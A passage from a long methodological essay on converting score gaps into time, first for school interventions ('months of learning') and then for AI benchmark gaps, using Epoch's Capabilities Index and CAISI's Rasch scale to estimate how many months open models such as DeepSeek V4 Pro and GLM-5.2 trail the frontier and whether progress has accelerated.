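They conclude that months can mislead teachers, reasoning that teachers know the test well and probably judge its scores most accurately. That conclusion is less certain than the ratings themselves. A rise of 1.1 points out of 120 looks like less than 1%, but the SD is only about 7 points, so teachers may have underestimated the effect when they saw it as a score. However, teachers who called themselves extremely familiar with the test also gave different ratings to the different units. The experiment shows that the unit changes how large an effect seems, but not which impression is right. NWEA's *Learning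 during COVID-19* goes too far when it states that months have caused teachers to "greatly overestimate" a programme's effectiveness.

The same researchers later repeated part of the experiment with 495 teachers. Results given in months again looked most effective, with an average rating of 4.57, followed by percentiles at 4.22 and test scores at 3.57. Both studies recruited volunteers online and only in England, so the samples may not represent teachers elsewhere.

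A smaller German study, *How useful are interpretation aids for communicating large-scale assessment results to teachers?* (2025), gave a less clear result. It asked 75 teachers to rate differences in reading scores between groups of children, such as boys and girls. The teachers found months more useful than standard deviations but slightly less useful than percentage points. A difference also seemed larger in months than in percentage points, by 0.40 on a seven-point scale, but not reliably larger than in standard deviations. The planned sample was 200 teachers, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The children were also in primary school, where high annual gains keep the number of months fairly small.

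Giving a range also affects how readers judge the result. In the later English experiment, some teachers read that the two months could be as few as zero or as many as four. On average across the three units, a range this wide lowered the effectiveness rating from 4.27 to 3.99 and trust in the information from 4.43 to 4.07. It had no detectable effect on how easy teachers found the information to understand. In a follow-up with 500 teachers, the range also reduced trust in the people who published the result.

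A report should include the range even though doing so slightly reduces trust. Teachers who saw no range assumed there was less uncertainty than those who saw even a narrow one, and most real trials are less precise than that narrow range implied. But teachers rated narrow and wide ranges as almost equally uncertain, so a report should also explain in words when a range is wide enough to include no effect.

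### Time units and recovery

Critics worry most that people will misjudge how long students need to catch up, but none of these experiments asked teachers about this. Suppose a group is 0.10 SD behind, or 58 days, and everyone gains 0.31 SD a year. The gap never closes, because the other students keep learning too. If the group learns 10% faster, it closes 0.031 SD of the gap each year and needs more than three years to catch up.

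Betebenner and DePascale argue that people who hear a problem described in units of time look for solutions in units of time. After early reports described how far behind students were, proposals followed for summer school, longer days and a longer school year. NWEA warns that teachers may also rush through the curriculum to make up the lost months, which it considers particularly harmful in mathematics. These concerns are reasonable, but the evidence for them is weak. Schools had been closed for months, so people would probably have proposed extra teaching time whatever unit researchers had used.

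The best defence of converting scores to time is that the alternatives can fail too. The testing expert Andrew Ho, whom Betebenner and DePascale quote, once thought it better to be complicated than wrong. By 2022 he had softened: "I'd rather people be interested and learn more than tune out entirely." Ho still thinks converting scores to months is a mistake, but he thinks comparing the percentages of proficient students without further context is worse. His criticism also weighs against replacing months with thresholds, the unit English teachers found most informative.

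Even critics of the unit find it hard to give up. NWEA at first chose to report its pandemic results mainly in test points and percentiles, but by July 2023 it said the average student would need more than four extra months of schooling to return to pre-pandemic levels in reading and mathematics. Researchers who use the unit should at least choose a suitable annual gain and add a warning about recovery.

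### Writing the result

The effect in standard deviations should come first, because the study measured it and other researchers can convert it again. Lortie-Forgues and colleagues suggest reporting more than one unit so that readers can use each to correct the impression the others give. A percentile or a pass rate with its starting level can serve as an additional unit. Days should come last, as a range, with the source of the annual gain used to calculate them. Days are better left out for older students, whose annual gain may be close to zero.

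Suppose a sixth-grade mathematics programme has an effect of 0.10 SD with a standard error of 0.03. The three kinds of test that Kuhfeld and colleagues compared put the annual gain at 0.24 to 0.41 SD. A report could then read:

> Students in the programme scored 0.10 SD higher in mathematics than similar students (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16), enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Sixth-graders usually gain that much in 44 to 75 school days, depending on the test. Allowing for uncertainty in the effect, the range is 18 to 120 days. We cannot infer from this how long other students would need to catch up.

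## Converting an AI benchmark gap into months

Frontier time has the same formula as days of learning, with the progress of the best AI models in place of students' annual gain:

months of frontier time = (score gap ÷ frontier's gain per year) × 12

If the frontier rises 14 points a year, a 7-point gap equals six months. This conversion works only on a scale where the frontier gains about the same number of points each year. AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, usually report the percentage of tasks a model solves, and the frontier's percentage doesn't rise by a steady amount each year.

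### Why percentages don't convert

Suppose the best model solves half the tasks on a benchmark, and AI then improves steadily. The best score might rise from 50% to 94% in the first year and to 99.6% in the second, gains of 44 and 5.6 percentage points. A 5-point gap therefore equals about six weeks of progress at the first year's rate and about 11 months at the second year's.

The ceiling of 100% also distorts comparisons between two models. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. GPT-5.5 led by 39 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges but by only 6 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Part of that contrast is real, since a model can be better at one subject than another. But on GPQA-Diamond GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek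 90%, so GPT-5.5 made less than half as many mistakes. On one mathematics test GPT-5.5 solved every problem, so no later model could score higher.

### How Epoch builds the ECI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets around the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that each model has a single level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. It then finds the values that best reproduce all the known results at once:

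expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function is the S-shaped curve from the Rasch model, so an AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12%, a model at 160 should score 88% and a model at 170 should score 98%. With a slope of 0.1, the same models should score 27%, 73% and 88%, so the benchmark would distinguish between models over a wider range. In the example of a frontier rising from 50% to 94% and then 99.6%, the slope is 0.2 and the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year.

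Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, much as shared questions link tests for neighbouring grades. If a group of models averages 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder for them. Enough of these links make it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if the two share no benchmark.

Epoch has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is, because the equation determines neither. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice does not affect a conversion to months, because using 100 and 200 instead would make both every gap and the frontier's yearly gain five times as large.

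A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Some results come from the models' developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. To limit this, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes results for others from independent leaderboards. It also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again.

### How CAISI builds its scale

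CAISI uses the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter IRT model, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. In April it used 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models, and weighted five subjects equally: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI reports capability on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving any given task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. An ECI point has no such fixed meaning, because its effect on a score depends on the benchmark's slope.

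The table compares CAISI's scores with the ones Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Model | CAISI | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 155.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 149.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 149.3 |

The two scales rank the models in the same order except for the bottom two, which score nearly the same on both, but no single factor converts CAISI points into ECI points. One ECI point corresponds to about 71 CAISI points between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, but only 35 between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rate of progress measured on one scale therefore cannot be used to convert a gap on the other into months.

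### Dividing the gap or matching the date

Dividing a gap by the frontier's yearly gain converts it into time. Epoch AI estimated that gain by fitting a straight line to the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The period begins with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line rises 14 ECI points a year (14.2 before rounding), so one point corresponds to about 26 days.

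The other method is to find the last date on which the frontier was no better than the model, then count the time since. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from this method. Like counting the school days between frequent tests, it doesn't require a rate of progress or a scale with equal intervals. It is more practical for AI than for schools because AI companies set new records every month or two.

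In date matching, a small difference in score can move the matching date by months, because the frontier stays level between releases and then jumps.

### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, which users can run only through the company that made them. Between January and late May 2026, the gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

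| Method | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| Date matching, if the open model only has to be plausibly as good | 4 months |
| Date matching, if the open model has to score higher | 6 months |
| 8 points divided by 14 points a year | 7 months |

Epoch's headline figure is four months. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. They allowed for uncertainty by drawing random samples of the benchmark results and refitting the index to each sample. If an open model beat an earlier record holder in at least 5% of the refits, they counted it as having caught up.

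This rule favours whichever model is behind, especially when the data are noisy. Suppose the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.5 points. An open model could then be about 2.5 points behind and still count as level, which takes two months off its lag at 14 points a year. With fewer benchmark results, open models would seem closer to the frontier even if the models were unchanged. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag the data allow than to a best estimate, and the stricter rule's six months is the better figure to quote.

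To show how large 8 points is, Epoch AI compares it with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the two models eight and a half months apart, more than twice the headline lag.

Dividing the 8-point gap by the yearly gain of 14 points gives 6.9 months, and the 90% interval for the gap becomes six to nine months. But the gap comes from the version of the index Epoch used in the spring, and the yearly gain comes from the September version. Refitting the index between the two raised the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the record holder in late April, from 159.4 to 161.7, while GPT-5 stayed at 150 by definition. On the spring version, the frontier gained only about 12 points a year between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, 8 points is nearly eight months. The gap and the rate should come from the same version of the index, just as an effect and an annual gain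 should come from the same school test.

All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers of open models work harder to raise scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also sometimes hold back their most capable systems, which a comparison of released models leaves out.

### Working through DeepSeek V4 Pro

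DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and it scores 149.24 in Epoch AI's September data. The table lists the models that raised the frontier over the previous year.

| Record holder | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 |
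| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 |

V4 Pro beats o3-pro but not GPT-5. The last day when no frontier model was better than V4 Pro was therefore 6 August 2025, the day before GPT-5 came out. That was 261 days, or 8.6 months, before V4 Pro's release.

Reading the date from the fitted line instead of the steps gives a lag of 9.3 months, because the line reached 149.24 in mid-July 2025.

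The third option is to divide the distance to the leading model by the frontier's yearly gain:

(161.71 − 149.24) ÷ 14.2 × 12 = 10.5 months

Division gives a longer lag than the fitted line because GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.5 points above the line, equivalent to about 1.3 months. GPT-5.5 Pro came out only one day before V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had released V4 Pro two days earlier, the leading model would have been GPT-5.4 Pro, and division would have given a lag of 7.9 months. The lags from date matching and the fitted line would have changed by only two days.

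Date matching is more sensitive than division to errors in V4 Pro's score. If V4 Pro had scored 1.1 points higher, it would have passed both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have dropped from 8.6 months to 5.2. With division, the same improvement would have shortened the lag by less than one month. Epoch AI gives V4 Pro a 90% interval of 147.5 to 151.2. If the other models' scores were exact, the ends of that interval would match dates 10.5 and 5.2 months before V4 Pro's release.

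The fitted line is less exposed to either problem, as long as progress has been roughly linear. It is probably the best choice for tracking one company over time. DeepSeek's new version of V4 Pro, released on 13 August 2026, scored 155.18. By then the leading model was Claude Fable 5, at 162.48.

| Method | April version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Date matching | 8.6 months | 6.2 months |
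| Fitted line | 9.3 months | 7.9 months |
| Division of the gap to the leading model | 10.5 months | 6.2 months |

All three methods show DeepSeek getting closer to the frontier, by 1.4 to 4.3 months depending on the method. Division shows the largest change, partly because the leading model in April was a day old and above the fitted line, while in August nobody had beaten the June record and the leading model was 2 points below the line. Using a different method for each month would distort the comparison more. Measuring April's lag by date matching and August's by the fitted line would reduce the apparent improvement to 0.7 months.

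### How the choice of benchmarks changes the answer

CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, because its performance was similar to GPT-5's. GPT-5 also determines the matching date in Epoch's data, so the two organisations' estimates agree closely. The estimates are not fully independent, because both use GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software faults) and a set of mock mathematics olympiad problems.

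DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates differ because they cover different tests. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 63% | 46% |
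| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (private) | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience, difficult science problems | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 94% | 96% |

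V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but is far behind it on the first three tests, which DeepSeek's report did not include. A developer that reported only the last five rows could fairly describe its model as equal to one released in February.

CAISI's eight-month estimate is the more credible one for general capability. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of the benchmarks were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. The estimate still depends on CAISI's choices, such as giving hacking and abstract reasoning as much weight as mathematics. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges, and it ran all models with the same agent software and a limit on how much text they could process. A model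 that works best with its own developer's software could score lower under those conditions.

The choice of benchmarks mattered more here than the conversion method. V4 Pro's estimated lag ranged from 8.6 to 10.5 months across the three methods, while switching from CAISI's tests to DeepSeek's cut it from eight months to two.

The same disagreement arose over a later model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which implies a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released two months before GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.8, released less than three weeks before it. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker on that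 benchmark than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

In this comparison, CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without that prompt, the model's scores were 5–10% lower.

GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 in Epoch's September data. Strict date matching puts it 6.9 months behind the frontier, close to the six months from CAISI's match. The fitted line gives 8.6 months, and division gives 8.8 months. Date matching gives a shorter gap because the frontier was below the fitted line in autumn 2025 and did not pass GLM-5.2's level until Gemini 3 Pro came out that November.

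CAISI's two assessments, made less than two months apart, put Chinese models eight months behind and then six. The gap may have narrowed, and DeepSeek's August score points in the same direction. But new records came about every two months in the second half of 2025, so a small error in a single score could account for the whole change.

### One model, several lags

A model can also be further behind in one subject than in another. CAISI fitted a separate scale to its hacking tests, and on that scale GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The overall lag of six months is therefore too high an estimate of GLM-5.2's lag in hacking.

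Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general index. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that in software engineering Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164.

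At the frontier's rate of 14.2 points a year, Astra was 1.7 months ahead overall and 2.5 months behind in software engineering. The second figure is less reliable because it assumes that software engineering scores rise as quickly as overall scores, which may not be true even though they share a scale. Converting a gap in one subject into months requires the frontier's rate in that subject, just as converting an effect on reading requires the annual gain in reading.

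### A model ahead of trend

Claims that a model is "ahead of trend" use the same arithmetic in reverse. A recent example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives it an ECI of 174. Epoch AI's model page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the best score of any model as 173 but doesn't name the model.

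The line that Epoch AI fitted in September, extended to 9 November, gives 167.9. Fable 5.2 was therefore 5 to 6 points above it:

(173 − 167.9) ÷ 14.2 × 12 = 4.3 months

(174 − 167.9) ÷ 14.2 × 12 = 5.2 months

The release date is the right date for this comparison. Comparing the score with the line's value in late November, about 168.5, would shorten the lead by roughly half a month only because time had passed.

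A lead over the trend always depends on a forecast, in this case that the frontier would otherwise have reached 174 in mid-April 2027. Date matching can show how far behind a model is, by counting from the date the frontier passed its score, but it cannot measure this lead because no earlier model had scored 174.

Individual models also scatter around the line. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record holder on 9 November extends up to 173.9. Fable 5.2 is at the very edge of that range, so its score is unusual but not enough to show that the trend has changed. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by early September, gave little sign of a change, scoring 166 when the line was at about 165.3. The frontier then rose 8 points in roughly two months, a gain that would normally have taken nearly seven. If the frontier has started to rise faster than 14 points a year, the lead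 converts to fewer months.

This comparison again combines two versions of the index. Epoch's page now gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 152, up from 149.97 in September, while Gemini 3 Pro has stayed at 153. Nobody can tell from these scores how much refitting has added to the top of the scale. If refitting added 2 points to Fable 5.2's score, the lead on the September scale would be 2.6 to 3.5 months. The evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about three to five months ahead of Epoch's September trend." A better estimate would require refitting the line to the November scores of the earlier record holders, leaving out Fable 5.2.

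The lead is also measured only on benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

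## Testing whether the AI reference rate holds

Converting a gap into time at 14 ECI points a year assumes that the frontier gains that much in every period, on every kind of test and on every part of the scale. Similar assumptions fail for students, whose annual gain varies with grade, test and the spacing of the scores. The frontier's gain varies in much the same ways, and it has changed so quickly that researchers have to decide whether to keep an old rate or replace it.

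### Before and after reasoning models

Epoch AI first split the record by date and found that frontier models gained about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards. In September 2026, it split the record by type of model instead. The table converts the same 8-point gap at each rate.

| Period or type of model | Frontier's gain per year | 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 points | 12 months |
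| From April 2024 | 15 points | 6 months |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points | 16 months |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 points | 7 months |

The two faster rates nearly agree. The slower ones differ partly because the first analysis goes back to December 2021 and the second starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the first analysis's slower rate of 8 is less reliable than the second's 6.

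Reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. At the older pace, gaining those 4.7 points would have taken about nine months.

No single rate can convert a score gap that spans this jump into time. DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3 on 26 December 2024, nine days after OpenAI's o1. V3 scores 133.1 in Epoch's data and o1 scores 142.7.

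| Method | V3's lag |
|---|---|
| Division at the non-reasoning rate | 18 months |
| Division at the reasoning rate | 8 months |
| Date matching | 3.5 months |

Date matching gives the shortest lag because o1-mini had raised the frontier from 130.0 to 136.6 in a single day, three and a half months before V3 came out. It is the right method here because it uses the frontier's actual scores. But V3's score is uncertain, and at the low end of its 90% interval the lag would be seven and a half months.

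The rate has held up well since September 2024. The frontier gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The fitted line is slightly flatter, at 14.2, because it uses all 13 record holders. The rate varied much more over shorter periods. It was 9.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 Pro, and 21 over the next six and a half months. An 8-point gap would equal ten months at the first rate and less than five at the second. These endpoints exaggerate the contrast, but they show why a rate should be based on a year or more of releases.

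The pace also differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. In this account, OpenAI sped up and overtook its rivals to become the frontier, while Anthropic kept its old pace until late 2025.

Epoch AI's September scores clearly support the part about OpenAI, whose best score rose by only 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 25 points in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because most of its speed-up in these data comes from one model, Fable 5. Anthropic's models gained about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, to Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and 23 a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. But from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, which came out only 12 days before Fable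 5, they gained 15 a year.

### Which measures sped up

If the acceleration appeared only in the ECI, it might be a quirk of the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore looked for it in four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, on a logarithmic scale so that regular doubling forms a straight line
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, which Epoch built with an IRT model
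- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so they compared the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores. They then added the next AI model's score, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until they ran out of data.

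The old rate fails this kind of test badly. Extending the line for non-reasoning models from February 2025 to June 2026 gives a score of 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

The researchers ran two further checks to see whether the result depended on quirks of the data. They dropped models one at a time to see whether the same curve still fit best, and treated any curve that fit better in at least 5% of these trials as a serious alternative. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which joined successive records with straight lines, because otherwise frequent releases can look like faster progress.

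Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for each type of model, described those three best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. However, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. If the two straight lines are right, one conversion rate works for the whole period since September 2024. If progress follows a smooth upward curve, 14 points a year is too fast for the start of that period and too slow for the end, and will be even less accurate next year.

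WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. That is plausible, but the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a real change.

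The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Progress may have sped up less in subjects where answers are harder to check. If progress in one of those subjects had stayed at 6 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal 16 months, but anyone using the general rate would report seven months.

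Estimates of the speed-up vary even for a single measure. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that progress on METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a METR update, describes a much larger change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to about three and a half months among recent models. The evidence that progress sped up is much better than the evidence for any exact ratio.

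### Whether the intervals are real

A rate in points per year also makes sense only if every point represents the same amount of progress, and benchmark results alone cannot establish that. With a slope of 1, the ECI's equation counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, because Epoch chose the logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the same results about as well but space the models differently.

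Epoch's equation lets benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope but gives them all a curve of the same basic shape, which real benchmarks may not have. For example, if half a benchmark's questions were easy and the other half extremely hard, scores would stall at around 50% while models continued to improve, and the equation can't represent that plateau.

Whether progress seems to be accelerating can depend on how a scale spaces scores. The table also shows three record holders on a second scale, where GPT-5 scores 100 and scores double with every 10 ECI points. Both scales rank all models in the same order.

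| Model | Released | ECI | Second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 238 |

On the ECI, the frontier rose by nearly 15 points a year in both intervals, which suggests steady progress. On the second scale, the pace more than doubled, from 67 points a year to 164.

Lags are less sensitive to the choice of scale, as long as the gap and the rate come from the same part of the scale. GPT-5.5 Pro leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12.5 ECI points, which is ten months at the frontier's pace between GPT-5 and Fable 5. On the second scale, the lead is 130 points and the pace over that period is 164 points a year, so the lag is nine and a half months. Using the pace from before GPT-5 would leave the lag at ten months on ECI but raise it to 23 months on the second scale. Date matching would give the same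 lag on both scales.

The 2024 acceleration depends more on how the scale is spaced. The record-setting non-reasoning models score between 126 and 138, and the reasoning models between 137 and 162, so the two rates come from almost separate parts of the scale. Stretching the scale below 137 by a factor of 2.2 would make the two rates equal, so the change in slope could come from the spacing. The spacing can't explain the jump, though, because o1-mini scores above every earlier model on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

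Real indices also differ in how they space models. On the ECI, Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to GPT-5.5 than to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but on CAISI's scale it is closer to V4 Pro. CAISI uses different benchmarks and a different equation, so the difference has more than one cause.

Benchmarks also change along with the models. A test that every leading model passes cannot distinguish between them, so benchmark makers write harder tests, choosing tasks that current models partly fail. Suppose that in 2024 they began writing more tests of multi-step mathematics and coding, just as companies began training models for those tasks. An index that included the new tests would shift towards the new models' strengths. Progress at the frontier would then seem to speed up, even if the rate of progress on everything else had stayed the same.

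This could also explain some of the agreement between Epoch's measures. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath and a set of mock olympiad problems, and the ECI uses the same olympiad set, so the two are not independent. METR's time horizon is better evidence because it is based on a different organisation's tasks, though those are mostly software tasks too. A direct test would be to run models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed, varied set of benchmarks and see whether the slope still changes.

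The index also assumes that one general ability explains most results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers need to validate this assumption carefully before relying on a single-ability IRT model. They can check whether models' answers to individual questions follow one pattern or several. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as a single item, which hides most of that detail. A benchmark average of 60% could come from a model that is fairly good at everything or from one that is excellent at algebra and poor at geometry.

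Simulations offer some reassurance on a narrower question, whether IRT can handle missing results. With simple averages, a model that has taken only easy tests may score 80% while a more capable model that has taken only hard ones scores 40%. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports that rankings based on averages become unreliable when results are sparse and the tests differ widely in difficulty, whereas IRT recovers the true ranking. This supports Epoch's decision not to average raw scores.

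But the researchers simulated the answers with the same type of IRT equation that they then fitted. They acknowledge that this favours IRT and say that the method still needs testing on real results. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly generates artificial models with known abilities, then checks how closely IRT can recover those abilities with between 25 and 1,000 models or questions. It draws every answer independently, although real models often share training data and methods and so probably make some of the same mistakes. Because these experiments build the scale into the simulated data, they can show how precisely IRT recovers it, but not that AI capability has equal intervals.

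The best defence of the ECI is that measuring a long-run rate requires some way of joining benchmarks together, because few benchmarks can measure differences both among 2023 models and among 2026 models. Epoch AI describes the shortage of benchmarks that span enough releases as the main limit on its acceleration study.

Frontier time requires only a scale on which the frontier's past pace predicts how long the next few points will take, not a perfect measure of intelligence. The ECI has come close to being such a scale since September 2024. The objections weaken a claim that AI is improving twice as fast as before much more than they weaken a claim that one model is seven months behind another.

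### Frozen and updated rates

Once the frontier's pace changes, a researcher can keep using the old rate or recalculate it, and the same progress will look very different depending on that choice. The fitted line for reasoning models rose by 24.7 points in the 21 months between September 2024 and June 2026.

| Reference rate | The 24.7-point rise equals |
|---|---|
| Frozen at the non-reasoning rate (6.4 points a year before rounding) | 46 months of progress |
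| Updated to the reasoning rate (14.2 points a year) | 21 months of progress |

The second result is true by definition. Dividing a period's progress by that period's own rate always gives the length of the period, so updating the rate hides any acceleration. The same problem arises in education. If every student had learned less during the pandemic and researchers had divided by the pandemic year's average gain, the average student would still have appeared to make 180 days of progress. Researchers had to use gains from before the pandemic to see a loss.

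An updated rate can also make a trailing competitor seem to catch up. Suppose open models were 8 points behind the frontier in early 2024 and are still 8 points behind now. Converted at the frontier's rate of improvement at each date, their lag has fallen from 15 or 16 months to seven. That is correct in one sense, because the frontier now gains 8 points in less than half the time. But the gap in capability is still 8 points, and a report that gave the lag only in months would suggest that it had shrunk.

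To say how far behind a model is, a researcher should use the frontier's rate of progress over the part of the scale that the gap covers. To say whether progress is speeding up, the researcher should compare it with a fixed rate from a named period.

The rate used in published conversions can change quickly. In November, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) discussed a METR graph of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In each of two pairs, the models differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay converted to three weeks of AI progress using the graph's trend of 29 points a year. At 14.2 points a year, the same difference would be six weeks. That figure is only an illustration, because a point on Anthropic's version may not equal a point on the ECI itself, but readers who saw only "three weeks" would not know that it depended on such a steep trend.

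Converting METR's time horizon into months also depends on which doubling time is used. A model that can complete tasks twice as long as another model can is seven months ahead at METR's original doubling time and three and a half months ahead at the newer one.

The choice would matter most in a safety rule. Suppose an AI company promised to pause if progress reached twice its earlier rate. The company would have to pause if it compared Epoch's rates for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which give a ratio of 2.2, but not if it compared the rates before and after April 2024, which give 1.9. If it compared each year with the year before, even a large and permanent acceleration would stop counting as an acceleration after about a year. A workable rule would have to specify the index, its version, the baseline period and the models to include.

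### The fall in pretraining loss

A dispute in November 2026 turned on a baseline rate of this kind. It concerned pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its success by the loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

A token is a word or part of a word. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

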